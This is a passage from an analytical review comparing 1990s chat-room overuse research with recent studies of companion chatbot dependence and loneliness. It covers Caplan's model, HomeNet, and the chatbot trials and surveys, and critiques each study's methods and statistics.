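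Companion chatbots are also more constantly available than early chat and MUDs were. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, people valued being able to turn to a companion at any time, and some described emotional dependence and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives. The posts do not show that availability caused the dependence, because the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse and told the program that extracted quotations to prioritize those about difficulty stopping.

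Chatbot users have also reported finding it easy to open up. A Character.AI user surveyed by Zhang and colleagues in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sometimes preferred a chatbot to a real person because "I don't feel judged or that they will ghost me". Namvarpour and colleagues likewise describe users who found comfort in confiding in chatbots.

The reason may differ, however, from the one McKenna and Bargh gave. An IRC user felt safe because the person who heard her secret did not know who she was. A chatbot user can feel safe because no person seems to be listening, even if she registered with her real name and paid by credit card. Namvarpour and colleagues distinguish how exposed a user feels from how private her messages are, and the company may keep everything she types. An IRC user who told a channel the same secret under a nickname might well have been harder to identify.

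### What used to interrupt people

Early chat users also faced obstacles that chatbot users mostly don't. They had to wait for particular friends to log on, and home users had to deal with hourly charges and a tied-up phone line. A parent who needed to make a call had an immediate reason to end the session, even if she didn't object to chat rooms.

These obstacles probably limited some people's use, but it is unclear by how much. Cooper lists affordability but doesn't estimate how much compulsive use a higher price would prevent.

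The Dutch studies suggest that people could lose control of their internet use without relying on university terminals, but they do not isolate the effect of price either. In the school study, 97% of pupils had internet access at home. By 2005 about 70% of Dutch households had broadband, which did not tie up the telephone. This access was already more like that of chatbot users than that of an AOL subscriber in 1995.

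Other people may also be slower to notice a chatbot user's long sessions. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, ten posts (3.1%) mentioned friends or relatives worried about the teenager's use, while 18 mentioned shame, often with attempts to hide it. Some families may have been worried without the poster mentioning it, so this is weak evidence.

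Removing these obstacles probably makes long sessions more common, but this too is an inference from how the services are designed. A service could test it by randomly giving some users a daily limit and measuring both their hours and how hard they found it to stay away. The two might not change together, since a teenager who is cut off after an hour may spend the rest of the evening thinking about getting back on. In surveys of 4,483 Dutch students and a separate group of 510 adolescents, van den Eijnden and colleagues found signs that strict parental rules about time online might promote compulsive use, while good conversations about the internet might help prevent it. However, the smaller group had volunteered through online banners, and parents may impose strict rules because they have already seen a problem.

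## Preferring online company and using it to manage mood

Chat rooms offered everyone quick replies, yet most people could log off without much trouble. In the early 2000s, researchers developed a model to explain why some could not. It became the main psychological account of problematic internet use, meaning use that is hard to control and causes harm. According to the model, lonely or socially awkward people come to prefer company online and use it to improve their mood. They then lose control of how much they use it, which harms the rest of their lives.

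### Distorted beliefs and weak self-control

Davis (2001), in *A cognitive-behavioral model of pathological Internet use*, focused on what people believed, whereas earlier studies of internet addiction had described behaviour such as withdrawal and tolerance. In this model, a person starts with a vulnerability, such as depression or social anxiety, which isn't enough to cause overuse by itself. The person then develops distorted beliefs that keep him going back online, for example that he is worthless offline but somebody online, or that the internet is the only place where people respect him.

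Davis also distinguished a specific form of the problem from a general one. Someone with the specific form overuses the internet for one purpose, like the gambler on betting sites in Griffiths's example. The general form covers a wider range of activity, much of it social. Someone who spends every evening in chat rooms with no particular aim would usually have the general form, even if they use only one program.

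The evidence for this model is mixed. Among 296 university students in Singapore, psychological problems were related to distorted beliefs, but the results did not support the model as a whole.

In *Unregulated Internet Usage*, LaRose, Lin and Eastin (2003) tried to explain loss of control over internet use without assuming that it was an addiction. People normally regulate a habit by noticing how much they do it, comparing that with how much they think they should, and adjusting. For example, a woman might see that it is one in the morning, remember that she meant to stop at midnight, and log off. Deficient self-regulation is a weakened ability to do this. She might lose track of the time, or she might know how late it is and stay online anyway.

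Overuse is a matter of degree, since almost everyone sometimes stays up online later than they planned. LaRose and his colleagues thought problems could begin when going online became someone's main or only way to relieve stress, loneliness, depression or anxiety. In their survey of college students, depression and habits formed to relieve it were associated with weaker self-regulation, which was in turn associated with heavier use.

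### A lonely man in a chat room

Scott Caplan, a communication researcher, combined these ideas between 2003 and 2010. He added the preference for online social interaction, the belief that one is safer, more confident and more effective with people online than face to face.

Suppose a 23-year-old man moves to a new city for work in 1998. He knows nobody there and thinks he is dull company because he tends to go silent in groups. He joins a chat room, where he has time to think of a joke before he types it, and people laugh. After a few weeks he is convinced that people like him only online, and he now has the preference Caplan described.

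A man starts going to a chat room to feel better whenever he has had a bad day, which is a form of mood regulation. It helps, so he goes there sooner the next time and stops doing other things that used to help, such as phoning his sister. Before long he is thinking about the chat room at work and staying on until three when he meant to stop at midnight. Caplan counted both the preoccupation and the late nights as deficient self-regulation. As a consequence, the man oversleeps, gets a warning from his manager and turns down a colleague's invitation to dinner.

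Caplan's 2010 version also has a direct path from preferring online company to deficient self-regulation. The man might stay in the chat room until three even after a good day, because he expects to enjoy himself more there than anywhere else.

Caplan (2003), in *Preference for Online Social Interaction*, found that loneliness and depression predicted a preference for socializing online, which in turn predicted harm from internet use. In the model proposed in Caplan (2005), *A Social Skill Account of Problematic Internet Use*, people who are bad at presenting themselves to others prefer to interact online, which leads to compulsive use and then harm. The model fitted the data well. *Reliability, factor structure, and criterion validity*, a 2026 study of Chinese college students, also supports Caplan's later model for social media.

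Caplan's participants answered questions about their loneliness, preferences, internet use and problems, and he checked whether his proposed paths could reproduce the correlations between their answers. A good fit is limited evidence of what causes what, because a different set of paths can often reproduce the correlations just as well. A preference for online company may cause someone's late nights in a chat room, but someone who has spent every night there for a year may also say he prefers it because he has few other friends left.

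Social anxiety is also a plausible starting point. Among 454 college students, dependence on online chat was related to fear of being judged badly and to a general fear of social situations, but not to fear of unfamiliar ones. However, compulsive internet users have reported feeling anxious when they talk to people online. Chat rooms may therefore have felt less safe to them than the model implies, presumably because people there could still judge them.

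In *Loneliness as the Cause and the Effect of Problematic Internet Use*, Kim, LaRose and Peng (2009) found that people who were lonely or had poor social skills could develop compulsive internet use, which was associated with harm to their work, studies and relationships. They expected this harm to make people lonelier, which would give them even more reason to go online.

A single round of questionnaires can't show that loneliness came both before and after the overuse, though the loop is plausible and resembles what posters on alt.irc.recovery had said about seeing less of their friends. Kim and her colleagues also found that social uses of the internet, such as instant messaging, were no more strongly tied to compulsive use than entertainment such as downloading files. This finding fits poorly with a model in which company is the main attraction.

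### Preferring a chatbot

If the man used a companion chatbot today, he could follow much the same path. Fröbel, Louis and Kenning tested this most directly in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed 280 users of Replika, an app that provides a single customizable companion, and 274 users of Character.AI. The participants averaged about 30 years old and came from Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

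Fröbel and colleagues replaced the preference for online interaction with a "parasocial preference" for the chatbot. "Parasocial" originally described audiences' one-sided relationships with performers. The researchers took their questions about mood regulation and deficient self-regulation from Caplan's 2010 scale and added measures of loneliness and pathological chatbot use.

| Link | Replika | Character.AI |
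|---|---|---|
| Preference to deficient self-regulation | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Preference to mood regulation | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Mood regulation to deficient self-regulation | 0.10, not significant | 0.05, not significant |
| Deficient self-regulation to pathological use | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| The same link among lonelier users | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| The same link among less lonely users | 0.43 | 0.51 |

These coefficients, including the one that makes the direct path from preference to deficient self-regulation look extremely strong, do not fit the rest of the results if they are standardized, as their presentation suggests. When an outcome has only one predictor, the square of the standardized coefficient is the share of the variation explained. For Character.AI, preference was the only predictor of mood regulation, so it should explain 0.81 squared, or about 66% of the variation, but the paper reports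 38.5%.

The path from preference to deficient self-regulation has the same problem. If the Character.AI coefficient of 0.95 is standardized, preference alone should account for about 90% of the variation in deficient self-regulation, but the paper reports 55.2% for preference and mood regulation together. The corresponding figures for Replika are 77% and 55.9%. The coefficients may be unstandardized, or there may be an error. If they are unstandardized, a Character.AI user who scored one point higher on preference would be expected to score 0.95 points higher on deficient self-regulation, assuming the same level of mood regulation. The relationship would still be positive, but 0.95 would not mean that it was almost perfect.

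Even the lower percentages imply a correlation of about 0.74 between deficient self-regulation and the two predictors combined, which is high enough to suggest that the questionnaires partly measured the same thing. Someone who can't stop thinking about his chatbot is likely to say both that he prefers it and that he is preoccupied with it. Translations of Caplan's scale have shown similar overlap. In the Chinese study, one question about compulsive use was also strongly related to the preference for online interaction. *The Japanese version of the Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale 2 (GPIUS2)* reports that the same question grouped with those about preoccupation instead.

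Fröbel and colleagues included three questions about the color blue to check whether people who agree with almost everything had produced the correlations. The correlations stayed about the same after they adjusted for the answers. This is a sensible check for careless agreement, but it can't rule out correlations that arise because two sets of questions overlap in meaning.

The measure of preference raises another doubt. Fröbel and colleagues adapted it from research on which airlines passengers prefer. A passenger can prefer one airline to others without preferring flying to staying at home, and a Replika user could likewise prefer Replika to its competitors without finding it safer or easier than people. So the study doesn't quite test Caplan's idea.

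Still, the link between preference and deficient self-regulation appeared on two rather different services, and it doesn't require a human partner. The man in the chat room stayed late because he expected to enjoy himself more there than elsewhere, and he could expect the same of a chatbot. This part of the model carries over to chatbots most clearly, though only as an association. Fröbel and colleagues questioned each user only once, so we don't know whether preferring the chatbot comes before losing control.

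### Using a chatbot to feel better

Mood regulation did not significantly predict deficient self-regulation on either service, contrary to Caplan's model. Fröbel and colleagues suggested that mood management might be only a minor reason people use these chatbots. They also acknowledged that a one-time survey was a poor way to study cause.

Mood regulation added little to the prediction of weaker control once preference was in the model. People who often went to the chatbot after a bad day probably still reported weaker control on average, because preference was related to both mood regulation and weaker control. Preference and mood regulation also overlap so much that it is hard to tell from the model which one matters.

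Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, had the advantage of measuring motives and problematic use a year apart. In August 2024 they asked people why they used conversational AI, and 114 of them later answered questions about problematic use. "Social" motives included relieving loneliness or having something to interact with, while "escape" motives included avoiding stress and responsibility. Both are close to what Caplan meant by mood regulation.

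A year later, people who had given any social motive scored about half a point higher on a 1-to-5 scale of problematic use than those who had given none. The difference for escape motives was about the same. Entertainment and practical motives also predicted problematic use, and the sample was too small to show whether any one motive mattered more than the others.

At the follow-up, participants also said whether they used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. This emotional use accounted for 77% of the relationship between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for how often people used AI. It also accounted for most of the relationship between practical motives and problematic use. Someone who first used AI for help with spreadsheets might therefore develop problems only after starting to talk to it about his marriage. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional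 use only at the follow-up, so they can't show that anyone's use had changed in this way.

Some of the relationship between emotional use and problematic use is also built into the questions. The original problematic use scale includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues kept this part, so using AI for comfort can itself raise a person's problematic use score. They dropped the question about failed attempts to cut down because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar ground, so repeated failure to stop does not count directly toward the score.

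The one-year gap also doesn't show that the motives came first, because problematic use was measured only in 2025. Some people may already have been struggling in 2024. Participants' motives changed little over the year, and their 2025 motives predicted problematic use in 2025 better than their 2024 motives did. Problems were also rare, with an average score of 1.62 and only seven people above the midpoint of the scale.

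A rough experimental test is possible because the participants had all taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. One group had to use an AI system for at least ten minutes a day for things like talking through personal struggles or managing stress. A year later, the 69 people who returned from this group did not report significantly more problematic use than the 45 who returned from the comparison group.

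This counts against the idea that emotional use alone soon leads to lasting trouble. But the groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Ten minutes a day as instructed is also very different from turning to a chatbot because nothing else helps, which is the situation that worried LaRose and his colleagues.

A survey of 404 regular companion chatbot users suggests why that difference might matter. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) sorted the users into seven groups by personality, relationships and chatbot use. The largest group, the "well-adjusted moderate users", often kept using chatbots for emotional support, but had strong social networks and below-average problematic use. They seem to have used chatbots to manage their moods without withdrawing from people.

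Using a chatbot to feel better seems to be a warning sign, particularly for someone with few other ways to do so, but it is probably not enough to cause loss of control. To test this, researchers could follow people who use chatbots for comfort and compare those who would rather talk to a friend with those who would rather talk to the chatbot. If only the second group lost control, preference for the chatbot would be the better explanation.

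### Whether it starts with loneliness

Caplan's model begins with a lonely or anxious person, and the chatbot evidence is most mixed on this point. Fröbel and colleagues found that loneliness strengthened the relationship between deficient self-regulation and pathological use. A lonely man who kept losing track of time might get into more trouble than a sociable man who did the same, perhaps because nobody was expecting him elsewhere. This finding places loneliness near the end of the path. They did not test the model's earlier step, in which loneliness leads people to prefer a chatbot.

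Suh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between loneliness at the start of the 2024 experiment and problematic use in 2025. Depression and anxiety may not have mattered much either, since people who had reported a mental health condition in 2024 did not have significantly higher problematic use. However, loneliness measured in 2025 was correlated with problematic use at that time (0.29). Problematic use may have made some people lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may have increased both.

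Lonely people may still be at risk despite this result. Those who dropped out before the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition, so the study lost many of the people for whom the model predicts trouble. With 114 participants, it could also easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that someone will become dependent on a chatbot because they were lonely when they downloaded it.

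The seven groups in the 2025 survey show a similar pattern. The table gives their scores in standard deviations above or below the average for all 404 users. Liu and colleagues measured problematic use with a shortened version of Caplan's 2010 scale, reworded for chatbots.

| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
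| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

About 39% of users belonged to the three lonely groups, but only the "lonely moderate users" had clearly raised problematic use. They socialized little, sought companionship from chatbots and tended to prefer them to humans, much like the man in the chat room. The "lonely light users" were nearly as lonely and often wanted companionship too, but their problematic use was average.

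A group that was less lonely than average had the highest problematic use. These "fulfilled dependent users" had the longest sessions and strong feelings about their chatbots, but they also had adequate social lives and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. Caplan's path from loneliness to problematic use doesn't describe them well. They may be closer to the keen gamers whom Charlton and Danforth called highly engaged, although they could also be in the early months of a problem that had not yet lost them any friends.

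The groups are only approximate. Liu and colleagues reported a silhouette score of −0.04, which means that, on average, users resembled the nearest other group about as much as their own. A different method could have divided the same 404 people quite differently, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the weak overall relationship between loneliness and time spent doesn't depend on the grouping. Longer sessions went with only slightly greater loneliness (0.10), and more frequent use had no significant relationship with it.

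Loneliness therefore seems to lead some people to problematic chatbot use, but it is not a particularly reliable predictor. The same could have been true of chat rooms, since the early surveys that supported Caplan's model did not follow lonely newcomers to see how many lost control of their use.

### From lost control to harm

Deficient self-regulation was clearly related to pathological use on both Replika and Character.AI, but this doesn't show that users failed courses, lost sleep or quarrelled with their partners. Fröbel and colleagues described preoccupation and compulsive use as key parts of pathological use, and the same two things make up deficient self-regulation in Caplan's scale. People who score high on one would therefore be expected to score high on the other. The last step in Caplan's path, from deficient self-regulation to harm, still looks the most secure, but mainly because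 people who can't control something are likely to suffer for it.

Caplan's scale has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' dependence scale when researchers add all its items into one score. The items cover preference for online company, mood regulation, preoccupation, compulsive use and negative outcomes, which are different steps in the model. A "fulfilled dependent user" could score high by preferring his chatbot, using it to cheer himself up and thinking about it often, while reporting little harm.

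Researchers have largely not tested whether losing control over chatbot use leads to harm, though it probably does in serious cases. A proper test would measure control at the start and then record harm separately, for example through grades, missed shifts or a sleep tracker. Researchers could also use message logs to count how often a user who had planned to stop at midnight was still writing at three, which is more informative than asking him months later whether he finds it hard to stop.

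## Effects on loneliness and social life

Loneliness may lead some people to online chat, but chatting could also make them more or less lonely. Posters on alt.irc.recovery blamed chat for lost friendships, while DePlane found support on a MUD. To learn which experience was more typical, researchers had to follow people from the time they first went online.

### HomeNet

Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began a study called HomeNet in Pittsburgh in 1995. According to Shaw and Gant's *In Defense of the Internet* (2002), the researchers recruited 93 families without internet access and gave each one a computer, a connection and e-mail accounts. They recorded how much each person used the internet, and asked about family conversation, social circles, loneliness, depression and stress at the start and again one to two years later.

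*Internet paradox* (1998) reports that, among 169 people in 73 households, those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families at home, had fewer people in their social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people had used the internet heavily to communicate, and communication usually benefits people.

The New York Times ran the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", but Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) notes that the effects were small. They were also differences between heavier and lighter users, so they do not show that the typical family had become sad and lonely.

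One plausible explanation was that time online replaced time with family and friends, and that online friends were a weaker substitute. This could apply to companion chatbots too, since time spent talking to a chatbot is also time away from family.

### Why the result changed

Kraut and his colleagues followed up 208 of the early users after three years. In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), they reported that the negative effects had dissipated, except that heavier users still reported more stress.

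The same paper also reports a 1998–99 survey of a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Heavier internet use was generally associated with better communication, social involvement and well-being. But it was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. Kraut's team called this a "rich get richer" pattern. For example, a sociable woman might use e-mail to arrange dinner with her friends, while a shy man with nobody to write to might spend the evening online alone.

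The early users may have changed. People who were new to the internet in 1995 might have taken time from their families to explore it in their first year, then settled down. LaRose and his colleagues suggested that the depression came from the stress of beginners' problems, such as failing to get a connection. That stress should have eased with practice, so it is odd that stress was the one effect that lasted.

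Kraut favored the explanation that the internet had changed, and told Carnegie Mellon News that it had become "a better place to be and live". In 1995, people were more likely to spend their time online with strangers. By 1998, far more people had friends and relatives online, and AOL's buddy lists and instant messaging made them easy to reach.

The sample had also changed, since at least 39 of the 208 people in the follow-up were not among the 169 in the first analysis. That change alone could have weakened a small effect.

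HomeNet also had no comparison group without the internet, as Shaw and Gant point out. The lack of one matters little for anything that affected everyone equally, such as a hard winter, because Kraut's team compared heavier users with lighter ones. It matters more for events that made particular people lonely and also led them to use the internet more.

A teenager who fell out with her friends during the study might have spent her newly free evenings on the internet. She would then appear in the results as a heavy user whose social circle had shrunk, even though the internet didn't cause the quarrel. If she had made new friends by the third year, the apparent effect would have disappeared. If the researchers had randomly chosen half the families to get their computers a year later, such quarrels would have been about equally common in both groups.

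*Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* describes HomeNetToo, a similar study of 117 low-income adults in the American Midwest. They were online for an average of 43 minutes a day, and a quarter of them for more than two hours. Over 16 months, time online had no effect on depression or on the number of close friends. This is good evidence that sitting at a computer is not isolating in itself. However, the participants sent only about three e-mails a week and hardly used chat rooms, which some of them thought were full of predators, so the study provides little evidence about online conversation.

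HomeNetToo is also weak evidence against Kraut's preferred explanation. Most of its participants probably had few friends or relatives online, like many people in 1995, yet they did not become lonelier. Having few friends or relatives online may have harmed only people who spent their time there talking to strangers.

### Five chats with a stranger

Shaw and Gant studied conversation with strangers directly. They recruited 46 psychology students at the University of North Carolina, 40 of whom finished the study, and put them in anonymous pairs. Each pair met five times in a private chat room over four to eight weeks. One student in each pair received three questions to discuss, such as what car they would buy or whether they read their horoscope.

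The students' average depression score fell from 13.20 before the first chat to 9.88 after the fifth, and their average loneliness score fell from 34.38 to 30.75. The scales have different ranges, so the two falls are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how much the students' scores varied at the start.

| | Before | After two chats | After five chats | Fall | Standard deviation before | Fall in standard deviations |
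|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 13.20 | 12.80 | 9.88 | 3.32 | 7.14 | 0.46 |
| Loneliness | 34.38 | 32.13 | 30.75 | 3.63 | 9.15 | 0.40 |

These changes are surprisingly large for five conversations about cars and horoscopes. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical student ended the study less lonely than about 65% of the group had been at the start.

The study can't show that the chats reduced loneliness, because every student took part in them. Loneliness may also have fallen because students make friends during a semester, or because each participant met the experimenter three times. If another 40 students from the same course had filled in the questionnaires without chatting, and their loneliness had fallen by 3 points, the chats would account for only 0.63 points, or 0.07 standard deviations. If the other students' loneliness had not changed, the chats could account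 for the full 3.63 points, or 0.40 standard deviations.

Shaw and Gant acknowledged the problem but thought the chats were the more likely cause. They argued that students usually become more depressed as a semester goes on. They also argued that if students were making friends elsewhere, those who took longer to finish the study should have improved more, and they had not. With 40 people, that comparison is a weak test because it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

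A single question accounts for almost all of the rise in one of the study's measures of social support. Before the first chat, only two students said they knew someone who would lend them $100 for tuition. After the second chat, all 40 said they did. Chatting with an anonymous stranger can't have given 38 students someone to borrow from, so the question was probably misprinted or scored wrongly. The depression and loneliness scores may be sound, but scores can improve for reasons unrelated to chatting.

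### Trials with chatbots

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which included friendships and belonging. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference was gone by the end of the third.

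This trial is better evidence about cause than Shaw and Gant's study, because both groups had the same weeks in which to make friends or feel miserable. But it compared a chatbot with a word game, so it can't show whether either was better than doing nothing. It could also have missed a modest effect, perhaps even one as large as the fall in loneliness among Shaw and Gant's students. By a rough calculation, a trial with groups of 78 and 77 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

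Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%) who had kept playing. This counts against the fear that anyone who tries a companion chatbot will have trouble giving it up, but it is less reassuring about people who seek one out, because these participants were paid to use it.

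The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI was much larger, with 981 participants. They asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial, but they also socialized slightly less with other people (the coefficient was −0.02 for both). If the loneliness coefficient is in points on the 1-to-4 scale, loneliness fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the fall in Shaw and Gant's study. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season had caused the fall.

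Random assignment does allow comparisons between versions of the chatbot. People who used a voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (by 0.03), but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for how long people used the chatbot, which the voice had affected, and this weakens the main advantage of random assignment.

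Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier (0.03) and socialized less (−0.05) than others who had started at the same level. This resembles HomeNet's first result and has the same weakness. The researchers assigned the voices but let participants choose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

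Participants in both trials also used the chatbots very little. Those in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. DePlane spent almost five times that long on MUDs in a single day. Five minutes a day is unlikely to displace much time with friends, so these trials are a fair test of casual use but hardly test the heavy use that worried people in the 1990s.

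Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), apparently the experiment whose participants Suh and colleagues questioned a year later. People assigned to talk to a chatbot about personal matters became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and their liking for time with other people increased. This is some evidence that moderate emotional use doesn't make people like human company less, although liking company more doesn't necessarily mean spending more time with others.

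### Who does better and who does worse

HomeNet's later result suggests that a small average effect could hide benefits for some people and harm for others. The trials offer limited evidence of this. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31, who had higher loneliness, lower self-esteem and more mental health problems, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their relationships. But the groups were small, and people may not notice that they have been seeing less of their friends.

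More than 25 years after HomeNet, Kraut returned to the question in a survey of Character.AI users with Zhang and other colleagues. The survey measured well-being with six questions, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Overall, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use.

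Zhang and colleagues found that this gap was wider among intense users and among people who confided more in their chatbots. Adding up the coefficients shows that companionship users felt worse the more they confided in a chatbot, but not the more they used it.

| | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Change in well-being with more intense use | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Change in well-being with more confiding | −0.30 | 0.08 |

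Among companionship users, those who used chatbots more intensely had about the same well-being as those who used them less. Among other users, more intense use went with higher well-being, so the gap between the two groups was wider at higher intensity. Confiding in a chatbot was associated with lower well-being among companionship users. The chat histories suggest one reason. The most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% of those conversations mentioned suicidal thoughts. People in that state would have had low well-being whether or not they had told a chatbot about it.

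These patterns also depend on about 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason from a list of four. When the researchers instead identified companionship users from how they described the relationship, neither pattern was significant. The overall link between companionship and lower well-being was more consistent, and appeared with both measures and in the chat histories. But part of that link is almost guaranteed, since half of the well-being questions were about loneliness, support or belonging. Someone who turns to a chatbot because he has few friends will score badly on those questions from the first day.

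The survey results also point against the "rich get richer" pattern, though this is only a rough check. The association between more intense use and higher well-being was strongest among people with few close friends and relatives. The coefficient was about 0.36 for people whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for people whose network was one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. The results fit both interpretations, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which is right.

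The size of a person's social network did not clearly change how companionship use related to well-being. Chatbots did not seem to make up for a lack of friends, but people with few friends did not fare especially badly with them either. Having more close friends and relatives was one of the strongest predictors of well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.5.

The Gallup survey of young people reported in November 2026 found a similar overall pattern. According to Gault, respondents aged 15 to 22 who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led respondents to AI, whether AI had affected respondents' social lives, or whether something else explained both the loneliness and the AI use.

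The same survey suggests that this extends beyond chatbots. Young people who often talked online to strangers or to friends they had never met were also lonelier than those who mostly talked to family or friends they saw in person. Better in-person friendships were associated with less loneliness, but better online-only friendships were not. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a news report on what appears to be the same survey, adds that safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more closely tied to well-being than online habits were. For a lonely teenager who uses a chatbot, problems in these areas may therefore matter more than the chatbot use.

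### A year of Reddit posts

The most alarming result comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting histories but wrote in forums about ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants such as Alexa, or films and cute animals. This is a quasi-experiment, which tries to imitate a trial by comparing people who seem alike, although nobody assigned them to groups.

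A program counted the posts that sounded lonely. Relative to the three comparison groups, loneliness in the Replika users' posts rose by 63% to 106%, and language about suicide rose by 28% to 52%.

Those percentages are large because lonely posts were rare, so a small increase in their number was a large proportional increase. In a second analysis, which compared changes before and after more directly, the difference in loneliness was between 0.44 and 0.58. These appear to be percentage points, which would mean about four to six extra posts in every thousand.

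Most of the difference also seems to come from a decline in the comparison groups. The paper's figures suggest that lonely language rose only about 3% among Replika users and fell 30% to 47% in the comparison groups. The result therefore depends on whether Replika users would have become that much less lonely without Replika.

There is good reason to doubt that Replika caused the difference. Yuan and colleagues matched Replika users with Alexa owners who had sounded equally lonely during the previous year. Some of those Alexa owners were probably having an unusually bad year and would have returned to normal afterwards. If Replika users tended to be lonely every year, they would have stayed about as lonely as before, and the groups would have diverged even if Replika had no effect.

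Another difficulty is that the program that detected loneliness was about 90% accurate on test posts, but most of the posts it flagged could still be mislabeled if few posts were lonely. Suppose 10 in 1,000 posts express loneliness, and the program correctly labels 90% of both the lonely posts and the others. It would find 9 of the lonely posts and wrongly flag 99 of the others. Posts in Replika forums might be especially easy to mislabel, because people there discuss companionship whether or not they feel lonely. If those posts were counted, they would have raised the total only in the second year, since nobody had posted in a Replika forum before then.

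The study makes it unlikely that Replika greatly reduced loneliness among people who discussed it on Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence that Replika made them lonelier.

| Study | People | Amount of use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Internet paradox* | 169, over 1 to 2 years | As they chose | Lighter internet users | Heavier users became slightly lonelier |
| Shaw and Gant | 40 students, over 4 to 8 weeks | Five chats | None | Loneliness fell by 0.40 standard deviations |
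| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults, over 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, over 4 weeks | About 5 minutes a day | Other versions of ChatGPT | Tiny average fall in loneliness; heavier users slightly lonelier |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 adults, once | As they chose | Other Character.AI users | Lower well-being with companionship use |
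| Yuan and colleagues | 1,984 Replika users, over 2 years | As they chose | Matched Reddit users | More lonely language relative to the comparison groups |
| Gallup survey (Gault) | About 16,000 aged 15 to 22, once | As they chose | Young people without an AI friend | Those with an AI friend were lonelier |

Like the early internet studies, the chatbot trials find small average effects, though participants' light use limits what the trials can show. Effects also vary between people, but the chatbot studies have not replicated HomeNet's finding that people with more social support benefited while those with less did worse. The larger associations come from studies in which people chose whether and how much to use a chatbot, so some of the difference was probably there before they started.

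### Relief and lasting change

A chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness every night and still leave her as lonely as before. Suppose a woman who lives alone talks to her chatbot for half an hour each evening and goes to bed feeling better, but a year later still has nobody to call in an emergency. A researcher who asked how she felt at bedtime would conclude that the chatbot was helping, but would find no change if he asked whether she had anyone to turn to, as one of the standard loneliness questions does.

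Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved people's mood and reduced loneliness in the short term. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users, one of whom said that the characters "help me cope with loneliness". These reports are believable and don't conflict with the Reddit results, because someone can cope with loneliness and still be lonely.

The Gallup survey found the same contrast with scrolling online. Six in ten young people said they often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely, and they found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet young people with good in-person friendships were lonely less often.

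People may also misjudge what a chatbot has done for their social lives. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score differently on the separate measure of social health. They may have noticed a benefit too subtle for the questionnaire to detect, or given Replika too much credit because they liked it.

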